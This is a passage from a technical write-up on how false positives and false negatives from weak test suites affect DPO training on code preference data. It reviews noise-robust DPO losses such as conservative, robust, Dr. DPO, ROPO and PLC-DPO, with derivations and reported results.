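Test suites written by language models may share a weakness. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) compared tests written by two models with four prompting strategies and found that negative and empty inputs were consistently among the least covered cases, even for simple functions. If most suites in a dataset omit empty inputs, programs that crash on them will pass on many tasks, and a model trained on the data could learn that it doesn't need to handle them.

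### What changes when the dataset is frozen

These experiments all used reinforcement learning, so the following conclusions about stored DPO datasets are inferences.

Storing the labels removes some of the protection against random errors. Gee and colleagues made 30 passes through their data. If a pipeline redrew the errors at a 20% rate on each pass, only about one label in 20,000 would be wrong on more than half of the passes, whereas with stored labels, one in five is wrong on all 30. The 20% tolerance that Plesner and colleagues observed therefore doesn't carry over to a dataset that training reuses many times. Storing the labels makes no difference with a single pass, as in the experiments of Nechnech and colleagues, because training uses each label only once.

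Random errors can still average out across pairs. At the start of DPO training, every pair has the same weight, so swapping the two programs in a pair exactly reverses its update. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs is swapped at random, the average update is multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$, as it is for flipped groups in GRPO.

Persistent errors don't average out within a task. Suppose a dataset has six pairs per task and 20% of its chosen programs are wrong. If the errors are independent, at least four of the six chosen programs are wrong in only 1.7% of tasks. If the errors come from weak test suites that accept every wrong program, all six could be wrong in 20% of tasks. In one contest problem that Chambon and colleagues describe, added tests removed a large group of false positives while rejecting almost none of the verified solutions. More pairs from a task with weak tests would only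 repeat the error, so a developer should add tasks instead.

A result from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, makes the difference more precise. They showed that if the chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently, the model that minimizes the DPO loss is

$$
\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta},
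$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the probabilities of drawing $y$ as the chosen and the rejected answer. Suppose the reference model writes all the programs, and program $y$ passes its tests with probability $s(y)$. Then $\pi_w$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,s$ and $\pi_l$ to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(1-s)$, which gives

$$
\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{s(y)}{1-s(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.
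$$

DPO therefore favours programs according to their odds of passing. At the earlier rates of $a=0.15$ and $b=0.05$, a right program's odds are 108 times those of a wrong one. With $\beta=0.1$, the formula raises that ratio to the tenth power. Wrong programs are then left with almost no probability, so random errors do no lasting harm in this ideal case.

Now suppose that `delete_all` fails its tests only when the machine malfunctions, and so passes 95% of the time, while a slower but correct program passes 90% of the time. The odds favour `delete_all` by 2.1 to 1, and raising that ratio to the tenth power gives about 1,800 to 1. If a faulty test rejects a correct program every time, the ideal solution gives that program zero probability.

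Real training stops far short of this ideal, and most programs appear in a dataset only once, so the model has to generalize from similar programs. The calculation gives the direction of the labels' effect but not its size.

Freezing the data also removes the feedback that shaped the arithmetic results. The model can't add more and more wrong answers that pass the checker, so a runaway collapse is less likely. It also can't try other styles of answer during training and switch to one that passes, so a correct style that the tests always reject stays labeled as rejected.

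### Whether false positives cost more than false negatives

Pan and colleagues used chat data to test whether the chosen or the rejected answer in a pair matters more. They took five answers to each of 41,633 prompts, ranked them with a model that scores quality, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different pairings. The table gives the results on AlpacaEval 2, which compares chat answers, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

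| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | – | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| Best | Second best | 33.6 | 79.0 |
| Second worst | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |

Pairing the best answer with the second best, which resembles pairing two correct programs, lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 2.9 points, while pairing the two worst answers, which resembles pairing two wrong programs, lowered it by 10.7. In another comparison, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen answers the same and widened the quality gap by changing only the rejected ones, which raised the score by at most 1.4 points. On this evidence, false positives should do more harm, since they lower the quality of the chosen answers.

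This may not apply fully to code, for two reasons. First, on GSM8K, where answers are right or wrong as they are in code, the two kinds of pair lowered the score by about the same amount, 1.4 and 1.1 points. Second, Pan and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that changing the rejected answers matters little if the change involves answers that rarely appear on the chosen side. False negatives don't meet that condition, because they put correct programs on the rejected side, and correct programs are what the chosen side should contain.

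Correct examples also helped in fine-tuning experiments on code. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) collected a passing and a failing program for each of about 41,000 problems and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model separately on each set. The model trained on passing programs scored three points higher. This difference is modest, given that the failing programs passed only 5% of their tests on average. However, both training sets also contained other code of good quality.

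In the same experiments, false negatives also hurt training. In a sample of programs that failed model-written tests, 49% passed tests written by human experts. Requiring programs to pass two tests instead of one improved the trained model by three points, but requiring three or four made it worse than requiring two. Gureja and colleagues found that the stricter filters removed a disproportionate share of hard problems. In a preference dataset, correct programs that fail such filters could also be labeled as rejected, which could do more harm than leaving them out.

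False positives are probably more harmful on hard tasks. On easy tasks, or when a faulty test always rejects a valid approach, developers have no good reason to assume false negatives are less harmful.

### The missing experiment on code preference data

No published experiment seems to have corrupted execution labels in code preference data at controlled rates and then trained a model with DPO, but several studies corrupt other kinds of preference data. *PLC-DPO* (2026) randomly swaps up to 30% of pairs in a chat dataset. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) does the same with summaries and dialogues, keeping the swaps fixed. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) makes the chance of a swap depend on the pair, which is closer to a persistent error.

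Swapping the labels of a correctly labeled pair always produces an inverted pair, whereas test errors mostly produce tied pairs. These experiments therefore concentrate on inverted pairs, the rarest fault in code preference data, and leave out tied pairs, which are the most common.

Nechnech and colleagues ran the closest experiment on code, using Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from single programs labeled good or bad instead of pairs. They split programs into functions, tested each function, and trained on both the function labels and the whole-program labels. They then replaced the function labels with labels from GPT-5.4 mini, which matched the test results for 94.1% of the failing functions but only 52.2% of the passing ones. The model trained on these labels did worse, especially on the harder benchmarks.

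If the test results are taken as correct, the judge had a false-positive rate of about 6% and a false-negative rate of about 48%. $J$ was therefore about 0.46, well above zero, but the judge's labels still led to worse training results than the tests did. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the error rate from that of the judge's particular biases.

The same project tested a partial remedy for false positives. Some programs passed the dataset's tests even though one of their functions failed its own tests. When training penalized those functions, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct solved 12.8% of the problems in BigCodeBench Hard, a set of difficult programming tasks. When training ignored the conflicting labels, it solved 11.5%, the same as with no function labels. The difference of about two problems is weak evidence that correcting the chosen side of preference pairs helps.

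A developer with a well-tested set of tasks could run the missing comparison by making two datasets from the same programs and trusted labels. One would have false positives scattered at random, and the other would have the same number concentrated in a few tasks, as happens with weak test suites. Any difference between the models trained on them would come from how the errors are distributed rather than from their rate.

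## DPO losses designed for noisy labels

Several versions of the DPO loss are meant to tolerate wrong labels. Most assume that every pair has a correct order and that the label reverses it with a fixed probability, the flip rate $\varepsilon$. This assumption may suit human raters, but weak tests mostly produce tied pairs.

### What swapped pairs do to ordinary DPO

Suppose that raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability $P$. After random swaps, a label favours answer 1 with probability $(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon(1-P)$. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, proved that a model that minimizes the ordinary DPO loss on these labels learns this probability, which simplifies to

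$$
P_\varepsilon=P+(1-2P)\,\varepsilon.
$$

Swaps therefore pull the learned preference toward one half. With $P=0.95$ and a flip rate of 20%, the learned preference falls to 0.77. The model still ranks the two answers correctly as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, but with lower confidence.

When a correct program is compared with an incorrect one, the preference probability $P$ is 1. With clean labels, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two programs' implicit rewards grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. With 10% of labels swapped, the learned preference probability is 0.9, and the loss is lowest at a gap of $\log 9\approx 2.2$.

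This result assumes unlimited data, in which the same pair appears with both labels. A stored dataset has one label per pair, and a large model can memorize swapped labels. Liang and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in a summarization dataset and trained Mistral-7B on it with DPO. GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the dataset's own in 56.8% of comparisons after one pass through the data and 48.6% after three.

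### Conservative and robust DPO

Let $m$ be the margin, the chosen program's implicit reward minus the rejected program's. The ordinary DPO loss for one pair is $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$, and swapping the chosen and rejected programs changes $m$ to $-m$.

Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes the losses for the two possible orders:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cons}}(m)=(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-m).
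$$

This is label smoothing, a common way to keep a classifier from becoming overconfident. It doesn't undo the effect of the swaps, however. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, pointed out that its average over random swaps differs from the ordinary loss on the correct labels. They wanted a loss $f$ whose average is the same, whichever way round the pair is:

$$
\begin{aligned}
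(1-\varepsilon)f(m)+\varepsilon f(-m)&=\ell(m),\\
(1-\varepsilon)f(-m)+\varepsilon f(m)&=\ell(-m).
\end{aligned}
$$

Multiplying the first equation by $1-\varepsilon$ and the second by $\varepsilon$, then subtracting, gives robust DPO:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rob}}(m)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.
$$

Because $\ell(-m)=\ell(m)+m$, both losses have a simpler form:

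$$
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cons}}(m)=\ell(m)+\varepsilon m,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rob}}(m)=\ell(m)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.
$$

Conservative DPO adds a constant pull against the label, and robust DPO adds a constant push toward it. The table shows how hard each loss pushes the model toward the chosen program when $\varepsilon=0.1$. A negative margin means the model favours the rejected program.

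| Margin | Ordinary DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.882 | 1.107 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.781 | 1.006 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.019 | 0.244 |
| 4 | 0.018 | −0.082 | 0.143 |

With an assumed label-flip rate of 10%, conservative DPO increases the implicit reward margin between the preferred and rejected responses until it reaches about 2.2, and reduces any margin above that. Robust DPO at the same rate keeps increasing the margin, because the size of its loss gradient with respect to the margin never falls below 0.125.

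Robust DPO compensates for wrong labels by pushing the model harder toward every label than ordinary DPO does. Suppose that ten similar pairs include one swapped pair, and that every margin is still zero. Ordinary DPO pushes in the right direction on nine pairs and in the wrong direction on one, for a net push of 0.4 per pair. Robust DPO raises this to 0.5, which is what ordinary DPO would give if all ten labels were correct. Conservative DPO reduces it to 0.32.

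Robust DPO handles the swapped pair worst of the three losses. At the start of training, it pushes toward the wrong program 25% harder than ordinary DPO does, and at a margin of 2 it pushes twice as hard. It relies on the other nine pairs to outweigh the mistake. Conservative DPO limits the damage from each wrong pair because it stops pushing once the model gives the label a 90% chance of being right, but it puts the same limit on correctly labeled pairs.

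Robust DPO also has no minimum on a single pair, because its loss keeps falling as the margin grows. A model can always widen the margin by making the rejected program less likely. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this problem in their proofs by bounding the model's parameters.

Their main theorem limits how far the learned parameters can be from the best ones. In the simplest case, a model with $d$ parameters whose log-probabilities depend linearly on them, trained on $n$ pairs, has an error of order

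$$
\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.
$$

Robust DPO needs $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs to match the guarantee for clean labels, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. The theorem assumes that flips are random, that their rate is known and equal for every pair, and that the starting model produces varied enough answers.

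In practice, a developer has to guess the flip rate or tune it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests values from 0.05 to 0.2 for most human annotation. The *TRL documentation*, for Hugging Face's library for training language models, describes a single setting between 0 and 0.5 that sets the rate for both losses.

### Giving less weight to disputed pairs

Dr. DPO does not need a flip rate. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, replaced the average loss over the dataset with

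$$
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Dr}}=-\beta'\log\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\exp\left(-\frac{\ell(m)}{\beta'}\right)\right].
$$

This multiplies each pair's usual weight by $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}$, divided by the average of that quantity over the data. At the default $\beta'=1$, the extra weight is proportional to the probability that the model gives the pair's label. If the data consists of one pair with a loss of 0.1 and another, wrongly labeled, with a loss of 1.0, their extra weights are about 1.4 and 0.6. With $\beta'=0.1$, they are about 2 and 0, so the wrongly labeled pair contributes almost nothing.

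Ordinary DPO gives the most weight to pairs with the most negative margin $m$, where the model's implicit reward is higher for the response labeled as worse. Dr. DPO at its default setting multiplies DPO's weight, $\sigma(-m)$, by $\sigma(m)$. The product is largest at a margin of zero and falls equally fast on both sides, so a pair has little influence when the implicit rewards strongly support or strongly contradict its label.

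*ROPO* reduces the weight of disputed pairs by adding a second term to the DPO loss. The term is $f=\sigma(-m)$, the probability that the model gives to the opposite of the label. A swap changes $f$ to $1-f$, so the average over random swaps is

$$
(1-\varepsilon)f+\varepsilon(1-f)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)f.
$$

For any flip rate below one half, this is smallest exactly where $f$ is smallest, so random swaps don't change the optimum. With the mixture in Liang and colleagues' main experiments, a pair's weight peaks at 1 near a margin of zero and falls to 0.59 at −2 and 0.31 at −4.

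*ROPO* also drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss during training. For each dropped pair, it samples new answers to the prompt and adds a pair that labels one of the original answers as chosen and a new one as rejected. With code, the new program may be right and the original wrong, so a developer would at least have to run the tests on the new program.

These methods treat the model's disagreement with a label as a sign that the label is wrong. But every margin starts at zero, so the model can disagree with a label only after training on other pairs has moved the margin. If weak tests accept the same kind of bug on many tasks, training on those pairs will push the model toward the wrong label. The pairs it disagrees with could then be the correctly labeled ones, such as those from the few tasks whose tests catch the bug.

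### Estimating whether each pair is swapped or tied

Two methods from 2026 try to judge pairs individually. *PLC-DPO* decides during training how far to trust each label, reverse it or treat the pair as a tie. It subtracts a running average from the pair's margin and divides by a running standard deviation. A high result counts as evidence that the label is right, a low one that it is swapped, and one near zero that the pair is tied. The method converts this evidence into three weights that add up to one, then uses them to mix three losses:

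$$
q_{\mathrm{clean}}\,\ell(m)+q_{\mathrm{flip}}\,\ell(-m)+q_{\mathrm{tie}}\log\big(1+e^{|m|}\big).
$$

The last term is smallest when the margin is zero, so it discourages the model from preferring either answer. Training begins with ordinary DPO and gradually adds the correction, most strongly for pairs where one of the three weights is much larger than the other two.

*PLC-DPO* is the most relevant of these methods to execution labels because it treats ties explicitly. But because it subtracts the average, a label can look swapped when the model only agrees with it less strongly than with most others. When the researchers flipped 5% of the pairs in a chat dataset, the method put 26.5% of its total weight on reversing labels, though mistakes already in the data may explain some of this. In the earlier example of code pairs from hard tasks, fewer than 1% are inverted, so a method that puts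 this much weight on reversal would mostly invert sound pairs and push tied pairs in a direction as arbitrary as the original label.

Meta-reweighted DPO, from *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, trains a small second network to give each pair a weight between 0 and 1. The network's inputs are the margin between the two implicit rewards and their sum. It learns from a consistency check instead of the usual set of trusted labels. The method translates prompts into Chinese and back, then adjusts the network so that, after a trial update, the language model ranks the answers the same way for both versions of the prompt.

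The learned weights separated flipped pairs from unflipped ones when noise was moderate. With 20% of labels flipped in a summarization dataset, flipped pairs had an average weight of 0.33 and the others 0.72. With 40% flipped in a dialogue dataset, the weights barely differed, averaging 0.50 for flipped pairs and 0.52 for the others.

Consistency is weak evidence that code is correct. A model that misreads Task 11 as a request to delete every occurrence of a character will probably misread it the same way after the translation.

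### What the flip experiments found

The 2024 experiments used small or early models, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on about 170,000 dialogues with different shares of the labels flipped. They measured how often the model's implicit rewards ranked unseen pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

| Loss | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
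|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 63.6% | 61.3% | 55.2% |
| Conservative DPO | 63.5% | 61.5% | 55.3% |
| Robust DPO | 64.4% | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 64.2% | 58.8% |

At a flip rate of 40%, ordinary DPO lost 8.4 points and Dr. DPO lost 7.4. Dr. DPO already had most of its lead with no added flips. Wu and colleagues take this early lead as a sign that the original dataset contains wrong labels, but a loss that is better in general would also produce it.

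*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found a similar pattern of slow and then rapid decline. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered performance by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points.

Robust DPO did best in an experiment that matched its assumptions. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and flipped 40% of the labels. On the flipped labels, robust DPO reached an average positivity score of 0.99, compared with 0.88 for ordinary DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO. Its score was as high as that of ordinary DPO on clean labels. But Chowdhury and colleagues had removed every pair whose two reviews scored within 0.1 of each other, so the data contained almost no ties.

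*ROPO* had the largest reported advantage. With 40% of the summarization labels flipped, Mistral-7B's win rate against the dataset's summaries was 75.8% with *ROPO* and 49.6% with ordinary DPO. *ROPO* also led by 16 points with no added flips, so resistance to noise explains only part of the gap at 40%. Liang and colleagues tested *ROPO*'s parts separately on a chat dataset. With 40% of labels flipped, ordinary DPO scored 82.7%, the modified loss alone 86.3%, and the full method 87.7%.

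The 2026 study of meta-reweighting compared several loss functions using Llama-2-7B, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. The table shows how much more often each one beat ordinary DPO than lost to it, in percentage points, over 800 prompts.

| Loss | Summaries: 20% flipped | 30% | 40% | Dialogue: 20% flipped | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | −22 | −24 | −15 | −21 | −21 | −9 |
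| Robust DPO | +33 | +41 | +41 | +25 | +33 | +22 |
| Dr. DPO | +44 | +52 | +37 | +40 | +44 | +24 |
| Meta-reweighted DPO | +48 | +53 | +50 | +45 | +61 | +24 |

Conservative DPO did worse than ordinary DPO in every setting, which is consistent with its weaker push toward the correct answer. Meta-reweighting usually did only slightly better than Dr. DPO, which is much simpler. On summaries, replacing the learned weights with the fixed weight $\sigma(m)$, which is almost the same as Dr. DPO's default, made no difference with 30% of labels flipped but lowered the score by 13 points with 40% flipped.

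*PLC-DPO* scored highest in its own tests. With 30% of labels flipped, Qwen2.5-1.5B trained with *PLC-DPO* won 61.9% of comparisons against a model trained with ordinary DPO on unflipped labels, compared with 56.9% for *ROPO* and 33.8% for Dr. DPO. The test had only 80 prompts, and *PLC-DPO* scored higher at 20% flips (71.3%) than at 5% (66.9%), so small differences mean little.

Another of its experiments comes closer to the errors in code data. The researchers replaced up to 30% of the pairs in a chat dataset with pairs whose answers had equal quality scores. As the share of ties rose from zero to 30%, *PLC-DPO*'s lead over ordinary DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. On the original data, however, removing the tie term lowered the average win rate on four benchmarks only from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the option to reverse a label lowered it to 51.6%.

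No published work seems to have tested these losses on code preference pairs. The closest task with checkable answers is school math, on which *TUR-DPO* (2026) tested a loss that gives uncertain pairs less weight. Flipping 30% of the labels, again at random, cut ordinary DPO's win rate from 58.7% to 42.1% and the new loss's from 62.8% to 51.3%.

The DPO variants for code that Nechnech and colleagues list in their 2026 review of earlier work concentrate the loss on error-prone tokens or selected regions of a program. This gives more precise feedback when the label is right, but it doesn't correct a wrong label.

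### Why the wrong share is not a flip rate

The parameter $\varepsilon$ is the share of pairs that are inverted, which can be much smaller than the share of chosen programs that are wrong. In the earlier example of hard tasks, 27% of the chosen programs are wrong, but only 0.7% of the pairs are inverted. Another 26.3% of the pairs contain two wrong programs, so swapping them would not make the chosen program right. A developer who audits the chosen programs and sets $\varepsilon=0.27$ would therefore overestimate the inversion rate.

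The flip rate applies only to pairs that have a correct order. Among those, the inverted share is

$$
\varepsilon=\frac{ab}{ab+(1-a)(1-b)},
$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the false-positive and false-negative rates. With $a=0.15$ and $b=0.05$, this gives about 0.9%. At that setting, robust DPO is practically the same as ordinary DPO.

With $\varepsilon=0.27$, robust DPO would add a constant push of 0.59 to every pair. At a margin of 2, the total would be about six times the push from ordinary DPO. A pair of wrong programs would get the same increase, so the model would learn a stronger preference for one bug over another. With conservative DPO, the model would stop learning from a sound pair too early, at a margin of about 1, where it gives the right program only a 73% chance of being better.

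The share of chosen programs that are wrong can also make the data look cleaner than they are. In the example of easy tasks on an unstable machine, only 4.5% of the chosen programs are wrong, but in nearly half of the pairs both programs are right.

Tuning $\varepsilon$ on held-out pairs won't solve the problem if the same kind of tests labeled them. Tuning would then favor the value that makes the model best match the tests' verdicts, including their mistakes. A developer would have to tune $\varepsilon$ on tasks with trusted tests.

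A single flip rate also doesn't suit every task. *ACES* (2026), a method for weighting generated tests, gives each test its own pass rates for right and wrong programs. It calls a test misleading if wrong programs are more likely to pass it than right ones. If most of a task's tests are misleading, its inverted pairs can outnumber its sound ones, which puts its flip rate above one half. Even without misleading tests, flip rates can vary widely between tasks. In an earlier example, the tests for a fifth of the tasks accept 75% of wrong programs, and the tests for the rest accept none. The tests for each task also reject 5% of right programs. The flip rate is then about 14% for the tasks with weak tests and zero for the others.

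Some losses let the chance of a flipped label vary between pairs. The method in *When Human Preferences Flip* learns that chance from features such as answer length. When the chance of a flip varied in this way, the method did better than ordinary DPO, conservative DPO, robust DPO and *ROPO*. For code, the number of tests and the task's pass rate would be natural features to try.

Some label errors may be impossible to detect from the pairs alone. In simulations, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) corrected 27% to 85% of swapped labels when the swaps affected only clear-cut pairs, and it corrected more as the pairs became clearer. No method could correct swaps on close calls. Many false positives are close calls because the incorrect program is nearly right.

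### Soft labels, task weights and dropped pairs

A soft label replaces the choice between two programs with a probability, $\hat p$, that the chosen one is better. Let $w$ be the probability that a task's chosen program is wrong and $r$ the probability that its rejected program is right. If a tied pair counts as half in favour of each program, then

$$
\hat p=1-\frac{w+r}{2}.
$$

In the example with a weak fifth of tasks, $\hat p$ is about 0.64 for the weak tasks and 0.99 for the others. Conservative DPO can set $\varepsilon=1-\hat p$ separately for each task. The loss then stops increasing the margin at about 0.6 on the weak tasks and 4.5 on the others, so the limit restrains training on the weak tasks and has little effect on the well-tested ones.

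*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) criticizes conservative DPO for needlessly forcing the margin on ties ($\hat p=0.5$) back to zero whenever other training has moved it. The paper's alternative multiplies the margin inside the DPO loss by $2\hat p-1$, so a known tie has no effect. For execution labels, this factor equals $1-w-r$, or about 0.27 for the weak tasks and 0.98 for the others.

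The alternative, shrinking the margin for unreliable pairs, weakens the push at first. But the loss is then computed from a smaller margin than the model has reached, so the push fades more slowly as the model learns. At a margin of 4, a pair from a weak task gets more than three times the push of a pair from a well-tested one. A developer who wants weak tasks to have less influence throughout training can multiply the ordinary DPO loss for those tasks by 0.27.

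These estimates may be wrong, whichever loss uses them. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) starts from a probability for each pair and modifies DPO to guard against errors in it. It also argues that label noise persists however much data a developer collects, which is certainly true of noise from a weak test suite.

Getting good estimates for each task is difficult, because a task with four passing programs, all of which survive an audit, could still have a wrong share of one half. It is more realistic to group similar tasks, for example by the number of tests and how often the model passes them, and audit a sample from each group. Trusted labels from that sample could also train a weighting network. When the meta-reweighting study used trusted labels in place of its consistency check, the results were about as good.

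*RE-PO* (2025) estimates reliability another way, by giving each human annotator a score that falls when their labels repeatedly conflict with what the model has learned. On a dataset with 227 annotators, it identified a group with clearly lower reliability. A developer could treat each test suite as an annotator, but a suite labels programs for only one task. If all the programs that pass a suite share a bug, its labels will agree with each other and provide little evidence that the suite is unreliable.

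When an audit shows that two programs are tied, a developer can remove the pair or use a loss that recognizes ties. In work on translation and summarization, Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry model with two extended versions that include the probability of a tie. The trained models became better at telling tied pairs from clear preferences. For code, removing the pair is simpler and loses no information about correctness.

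Reducing a task's weight can't fix it if every passing program is wrong, because even a small update from that task would be useless or harmful. Dropping the task is safer unless someone can repair its tests. In the example where a fifth of tasks have weak tests, dropping those tasks would remove all the wrong chosen programs, which make up 13% of the total. It would also discard the roughly one third of their pairs that are sound, but those are only 6% of the dataset.
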